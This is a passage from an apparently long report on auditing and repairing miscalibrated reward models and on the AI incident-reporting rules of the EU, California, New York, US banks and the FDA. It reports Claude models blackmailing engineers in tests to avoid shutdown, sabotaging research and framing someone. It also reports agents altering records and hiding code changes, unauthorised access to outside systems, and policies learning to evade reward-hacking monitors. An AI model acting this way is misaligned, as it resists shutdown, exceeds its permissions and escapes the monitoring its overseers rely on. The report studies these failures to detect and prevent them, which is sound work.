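The votes that triggered the alarm can't also confirm it. If a developer monitors many groups and investigates the worst one, chance has probably made that group look worse than it is. The audit team should draw a new random sample and have it labeled by people who did not provide the earlier votes and are not told which result would confirm the alarm.

In the running example, 200 labels on comparisons that the model rates near 80% are enough to check the alarm. The team could decide beforehand to confirm the fault if the favourite wins 145 times or fewer. A count that low would occur about 0.7% of the time if the model is sound, and 99% of the time if the true rate is 65%. Given a 27% chance that the alarm is real, a failed test raises it to about 98% and a passed test lowers it to less than 1%. At the rates reported earlier, fewer than 20 annotators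 can label 200 pairs in about half a working day.

The fresh labels have to test for the fault that the alarm suggests. If the alarm was for a rise in flattery, the labels should come from fact checks rather than votes on which answer people like. If the fresh labels don't confirm the fault, the developer can lift the containment.

### Finding the cause

If the developer has kept its starting policy and the comparisons it used at launch, three batches of new votes will separate the commonest causes:

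- old prompts with the answers from launch
- this week's prompts with answers from the starting policy
- this week's prompts with answers from the current policy.

The reward model predicts the votes in each batch. At 200 labels per batch, this costs $60 to $930 in total. The table also includes patterns from other checks.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Test pairs with known answers come back wrong | Data fault | Fix the logging and leave the model alone |
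| Probabilities are equally overconfident in all three batches, and were at launch | Overconfidence since training | Recalibrate |
| Launch answers passed at launch but fail with new votes | Changed preferences | Retrain on recent votes, unless the product itself changed users' tastes |
| Launch answers pass, but new prompts fail even with the starting policy's answers | New topics or users | Label more of these cases and use a fallback for them meanwhile |
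| Only the current policy's answers fail | Overoptimisation | Roll back the policy, add its answers to the reward model's training data, strengthen the penalty |
| Odds among three answers don't multiply, and more data doesn't help | Unsuitable model form | Use separate scores for different groups, or a model that doesn't give each answer a single score |
| Predictions match votes, but fact checks or later outcomes get worse | Labels that reward the wrong thing | Change what the labels measure |
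| A world model's error jumps for one measurement | A damaged part or a local change | Inspect the part, or retrain on recent experience |

Retraining on the latest votes is the right repair for only some of these causes. Repairing the reward model does not change any policy already trained on it, so that policy needs its own repair.

An alarm can have several causes at once. If new votes fall 5 points short of the forecasts on the launch answers and 15 points short on the current policy's answers, a change in tastes may explain 5 points of the larger shortfall and overoptimisation the other 10. But with 200 labels per batch, a 10-point difference between batches is only a little more than two standard errors, so the developer should collect more labels before choosing an expensive repair.

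Trying repairs can also help diagnose a problem. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, they considered three explanations: the training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally encouraged the behaviour, other training had generalised badly, or safety training had left gaps. Better safety data improved the behaviour, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which should have brought the problem back if it had been the source. They concluded that gaps were largely responsible, because nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without tool use.

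Kutasov and colleagues also got worse results when they selected training examples using the preference model's scores than when they used a language model that they had told what to look for. They think the preference model was poorly calibrated for these situations. That matches the pattern in the table for new kinds of input.

### Judging a repair on checks it did not use

Suppose a developer tries 20 repairs to a reward model, none of which improves its true accuracy of 65%, and the repaired versions make unrelated mistakes. If the developer tests them all on the same 200 labels, the best one will appear about 71% accurate by luck. That version would score about 65% on a fresh set of labels.

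Testing a repair only on fresh examples of the same kind can miss that it was too narrow. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in dilemmas resembling their tests. The average rate of misconduct on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its values reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set to about 1%, but scores on separate automated audits did not improve. The researchers call training on examples so similar to the tests risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

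Kutasov and colleagues got better results from a second repair, which trained the model on conversations where a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. This data looked much less like the test, yet it achieved the same improvement with 3 million tokens (pieces of text) instead of 85 million. The model also did better on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment. That is a good reason to prefer the second repair, although a developer who kept adjusting the training to raise the broader score would eventually need a new assessment too. Anthropic later published case studies in which agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person, although it had already reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

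The problem is worse if the developer builds a check into training. One common repair for reward hacking is to add a monitor that penalises the policy for suspicious answers. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tried this with a small language model on three tasks (writing code, answering medical questions and writing biographies), repeating each experiment ten times. In the coding task, the policy learned to evade simple versions of the monitors in most runs, and a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its success during training.

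Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. At 70% or 90% accuracy, these did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. A policy can learn to exploit the pattern in a real monitor's mistakes, which random mistakes lack. Heavier penalties suppressed more hacking but also led to more evasion. Better designs worked on the medical and biography tasks, in some cases keeping hacking at its level before training, so penalising suspicious answers can be a useful repair. But once a policy has trained against a monitor, a low number of flags from that monitor is weak evidence of good behaviour. The developer should keep at least one other monitor out of training and have people read a random sample of answers.

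Developers can hold back known faults in the same way. In Anthropic's *auditing hidden objectives*, researchers taught a model about 52 errors that reward models make, trained it to exploit 47 of them, and tested whether it also exploited the other five. A developer could use 47 of 52 known faults to make a repair and the other five to test it. If the repair had only an even chance of fixing each unseen fault, it would fix all five about 3% of the time, so success on all five is fairly good evidence that it works more broadly. The five should differ in kind from the 47. If all 52 concern long answers, for instance, success is little evidence that the repair also works for flattery.

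Revalidation should also cover how the product uses the reward model. Liu and colleagues, in their survey of reward models for reasoning, warn that a model's accuracy on pairs may not match how well it performs when choosing the best of many answers or in reinforcement learning. If the product picks from sixteen answers, the auditors should have people compare the repaired model's picks with the old model's. If developers use the model for training, they should train a test policy with the repaired model and audit the results. They also need to repeat the checks the old model passed, since a repair for Hindi can make the model worse in English.

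### Returning to service

The developer should write the criteria for returning the model to use before the repair begins, while nobody yet knows which of them the repair will meet. The criteria should cover the monitoring as well as the model. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic as saying that it will restore live internet access for its evaluations once it confirms that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these". A developer can test this by planting known cases in the logs. A monitor that catches all 60 planted cases probably misses fewer than 5% of such cases, though it may still miss other kinds. Criteria can also apply to staff. Axios reports that Anthropic's reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous roles.

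Returning the repaired model to service gradually limits the damage if the repair has failed. If the system handles a million conversations a day and the repaired model gets 1% of them, a harm that affects one conversation in 1,000 would occur about ten times a day instead of 1,000 times. Auditors can sample from these 10,000 daily conversations, and if they find no harm in 3,000, the developer can increase the repaired model's share. The containment measure should stay ready throughout. The monitor should start a new e-process for the repaired model, since evidence about the old forecasts doesn't apply to the new ones.

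### Finding earlier cases and keeping the record

Once the developer knows what a fault looks like, it should search old logs for earlier cases. The false murder tip went unnoticed in Anthropic's logs for 72 days, from 18 July until the company found it on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic published its report on 9 October, and the Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The tip caused little harm because it had gone to spam, but the delay would have been the same if detectives had acted on it.

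A first search may miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a separate set of incidents, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it found that the scan had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those.

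The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding known cases is a useful test of a search, but four cases are too few to show that the search misses few incidents. A search that missed 40% of incidents would still find all four about 13% of the time. Anthropic already knew about these four, so its search may also have been better suited to incidents like them.

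The record should show when the fault began, when the alarm sounded, when containment took effect and when service resumed. It should also list the model versions, the people affected, and each decision with the reason for it. It should include false alarms. After 20 or 30 alarms, the developer can replace the assumed 27% with the share of alarms that fresh labels confirmed, and recalculate when containment is worthwhile.

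## What laws and official guidance require once a fault is found

A developer that keeps such a record may have to send part of it to a regulator. Most rules on AI incidents require a report only after somebody has been hurt or something important has broken. A few require one earlier, but the most important of these, a European Union rule, doesn't apply until December 2027.

The running example shows the differences. Suppose an audit team confirms in December 2026 that people choose the favourite 65% of the time where the reward model predicts 80%. The developer has already released a chatbot trained with this reward model, and nobody is known to have been harmed. In the last two rows of the table, a bank or a medical device uses the same reward model.

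| Rules | Force in December 2026 | Must the company report this fault? | What it must report, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (largest general-purpose models) | Binding | No | Serious incidents, without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, Article 20 (high-risk systems) | Binding from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Not for a chatbot; for a high-risk system, only if the fault creates a risk to people | Such risks, immediately |
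| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Probably no practical effect before December 2027 | No | Serious incidents, within 2, 10 or 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Binding | No | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Almost certainly not | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Standards not yet due | Standards not yet due |
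| US guidance for banks | Advisory | No | Nothing, though other laws may apply |
| US medical device rules | Binding | Only if it could seriously hurt a patient | Dangerous malfunctions, usually within 30 days |

### Corrective action under the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include safety components of regulated products (Annex I) and systems for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing (Annex III). An ordinary chatbot isn't high-risk, but a hiring tool would be if it used the reward model to rank applicants' written answers by how much recruiters would like them.

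Article 20 sets duties for the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, that apply even if no one has been hurt. If the provider has reason to think the system doesn't meet the Act's requirements, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell its distributors and the organisations that use it. If the system also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must immediately investigate the causes and inform the supervising authority.

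Whether a miscalibrated hiring tool breaks the requirements depends partly on what the provider has promised. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider has to state in the instructions. If the provider states that the tool's 80% predictions are right 80% of the time, a true rate of 65% is hard to defend. If the error is the same for every applicant and leaves the ranking unchanged, the provider has to correct it but probably has no risk to report. But if the error mostly affects people writing in their second language, the tool may be discriminating against them, and the provider would have to tell the authority.

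Article 20 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 amended the Act and postponed that date. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems such as the hiring tool, and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. In the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the legislators attribute the delay to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one finished standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

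A type of system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. If retraining the reward model counted as a significant change, a provider that fixed a known fault would have to meet all the high-risk duties, and might put off the repair to avoid them.

### Monitoring and serious incidents

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life, and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The Act doesn't prescribe a statistic or a sample size. The Commission had the power to impose a binding template for the monitoring plan, but the 2026 amendments replaced that power with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. A provider could reasonably build its plan around random audit labels and a calibration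 test with a tolerance set in advance.

Article 73 covers serious incidents. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must do so no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 days for a death and two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. It may send an incomplete report first. Miscalibration alone is not a serious incident, but it becomes one if the hiring tool has already rejected people in breach of discrimination law, even though nobody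 has been physically hurt.

Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system during its investigation in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is another reason to archive the model and its logs before changing anything.

Reports normally go to the authority in the country where the incident happened. Under the amendments, if the same company or group of companies built both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it, it reports instead to the European Commission's AI Office, which passes the information on. This exception doesn't cover some systems, including those built into regulated products and many of those that banks provide. The AI Office can order a company to keep relevant data and can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day the company fails to comply with certain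 orders.

It is less clear when Articles 72 and 73 start to apply, but in practice their duties probably begin in December 2027. They are in a different chapter from Article 20, and the recital explaining the postponement doesn't mention them, which suggests that the general date of 2 August 2026 still holds. However, they concern only high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the article that defines those systems.

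Robots that plan with world models will often come under separate rules for machinery. The amendments require the Commission to add duties matching Articles 72 and 73 to those rules, and these duties must apply by 2 August 2028.

### The largest general-purpose models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already applies, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. It covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the models against theft and attack. They must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures.

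The Act sets no deadline in days, but companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice for these models agree to send a first report within two days of learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The European Parliament notes that following the Code, unlike following a harmonised standard, doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act.

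The developer in the running example therefore has nothing to report to the AI Office. A fault in a reward model used to train the chatbot to refuse requests for help with weapons would be more serious, because it could undermine the developer's assessment of a systemic risk. The developer would have to reassess and reduce that risk, but would still have to report under Article 55 only if a serious incident occurred.

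### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

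The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm: a death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, a death or injury after the developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property in a single incident. The fourth kind, which requires no actual harm, occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

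California requires developers to report some problems before anyone is hurt, but a miscalibrated reward model is not one of them. A chatbot that flatters its users probably is not either. However, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for breaking it. If a developer promised in its framework to disclose confirmed faults in reward models, it would have to do so.

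New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments brought it closer to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The main difference for incidents is the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours in New York (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*) and 15 days in California. Three days is roughly enough to confirm a fault on fresh labels but often not to find its cause.

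Reports will go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. A report must give the date, a short plain description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that members of the public can report incidents. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the office may accept federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for reporting. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, the state attorney general can enforce the law, but private citizens can't sue under it. The fault in the running example almost certainly doesn't qualify, because New York uses California's definition of catastrophic risk.

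### The White House accord

Six companies have made voluntary commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the current administration's term for AI in general) of 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

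The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. Until the standards are out, it isn't clear whether auditors will have to examine reward models. If the standards required companies to show how often their models' forecasts came true, the auditor could see the fault in the running example, but no one would have to tell the government unless a further rule required it.

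### What bank supervisors advise

Since April 2011, bank supervisors have recommended comparing models' forecasts with what actually happened, which they call outcomes analysis. That month, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk management, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7. They also asked banks to monitor their models continuously.

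If a bank's model predicts that 2% of 10,000 loans will default, the bank should expect about 200 defaults, with a standard deviation of 14 if borrowers default independently. 300 defaults would be about seven standard deviations above the expected number. This is the same test as counting how often a reward model's top-scored response wins. Defaults that cluster in a recession can cause false alarms, as correlated votes do.

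The agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. Under this guidance, a bank should consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding a model that persistently misses the bank's own thresholds. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", which is criticism from experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. An AI developer could adopt the same practice by giving its audit team the power to delay a release, since the team would have little effect without it.

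The guidance is not compulsory, and the agencies state that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism, although they can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI. A reward model turns text into a numerical estimate, so it arguably fits the definition of a model, but an examiner might well treat one inside a chatbot as part of an excluded system. The OCC says in its own notice, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that a request for information on banks' use of AI will follow.

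The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, partly fills this gap. It is a framework for bank examiners and deals mainly with generative and agentic systems. The OCC suggests judging risk by what could go wrong rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

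Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the OCC's framework, which creates no enforceable requirements. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. For more consequential uses, a bank may document and test how it would detect a failure, suspend the system and continue without it. Internal reports may include incidents and exceptions to controls.

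Under this guidance, a bank that found the reward model in its customer-service chatbot was miscalibrated would tell the responsible manager and consider a repair. The guidance would not require the bank to notify the agency that supervises it, though other laws or the bank's contracts might require notice. If the bank had bought the chatbot, it might not have access to the reward model's predictions, so it would benefit from negotiating for access before signing the contract.

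### Approving a medical repair in advance

A company normally needs a new review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change to a medical device. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The company can then make the changes described in the plan without another review, which can speed up repairs.

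The FDA's advisory guidance recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and how the company will control those risks.

For example, a regulated device might draft several pieces of advice for a patient with diabetes and show the one its reward model scores highest. The plan might allow the company to retrain the reward model every three months on new comparisons by doctors. It could require the new version to be at least as accurate as the old one in every age group, on cases neither version has seen, and require the company to restore the old version if patients' results get worse. The company would have to write these criteria before it knew which repair it needed.

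A plan covers only changes that the company foresaw. If the audit showed that doctors' votes were the wrong target and the company wanted to train on patients' blood sugar instead, the change would probably need a new review.

The duty to report a fault is separate from approval of a repair. Under the FDA's medical device reporting rules, a manufacturer has 30 days to report that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

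For the diabetes device, the size of the calibration error therefore matters less than its effect. If the reward model is overconfident but still picks sound advice, the company has nothing to report. If the model ranks a dangerous dose of insulin above a safe one, the company probably has to report this even if a nurse caught the error in time. If the company corrects devices already in use in order to reduce a health risk, it generally has to tell the FDA within 10 working days of starting the correction. For other corrections, it keeps a record of the correction and its reasons for not reporting it.

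### Should companies have to report faults before they cause harm?

One argument for such a duty is that some harms never produce an incident that anyone can report. Suppose a chatbot's flattery raises the share of patients who stop taking a medicine from 1.0% to 1.2%. Among 100,000 patients, 200 more people stop, but they can't be told apart from the 1,000 who would have stopped anyway. The chance that the chatbot was responsible in any one case is about 17%. A company could argue that no single case shows a reasonable likelihood of a causal link, even though its own audit of the reward model had revealed the problem months earlier.

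Early reports would also let a regulator warn other companies. Developers often train on the same public preference data or start from the same open models, so a fault that one finds may be present in many products. The regulator would also learn how common these faults are, which it can't work out from the few that end in serious harm.

The main practical objection is that a regulator would receive more reports than it could use. Every reward model is miscalibrated somewhere, and with the 50 weekly checks assumed earlier, each developer would also have about 130 false alarms a year. Requiring developers to confirm each alarm on 200 fresh labels before reporting it would cut the false alarms to roughly one a year.

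A harder problem is that the reporting duty would fall on companies that look for faults. A company that collects no audit labels has nothing to report, and a careful company might cut back its audits to avoid trouble. A reporting duty therefore needs a monitoring duty like the one in Article 72, and some protection for those who report. American aviation has had such protection since the 1970s. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to NASA's confidential reporting system can usually avoid a penalty. Confidentiality would matter for AI as well, because a description of an unrepaired fault could show attackers how to exploit it.

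Opponents can also point out that there is no agreed definition of a fault. Hochul objected that New York's original bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", and a rule covering "miscalibrated reward models" would deserve the same complaint. A calibration gap of 15 points may be harmless in a product that only ranks answers, but even three points could matter in one that decides when to call a doctor.

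The FDA's test for malfunctions seems the best starting point, because it depends on what would happen if the fault recurred. A similar rule for AI developers could require a confidential report once fresh labels confirm a fault in a released system and the fault would be likely to cause serious harm if it continued. The developer would only have to record the miscalibration in the running example, but would have to tell the regulator about a reward model that favoured dangerous advice about medicines, even if no patient had yet followed that advice. Article 20 will require something similar for high-risk systems in the EU from December 2027, but it won't cover the general-purpose chatbots that many people ask about medicines.
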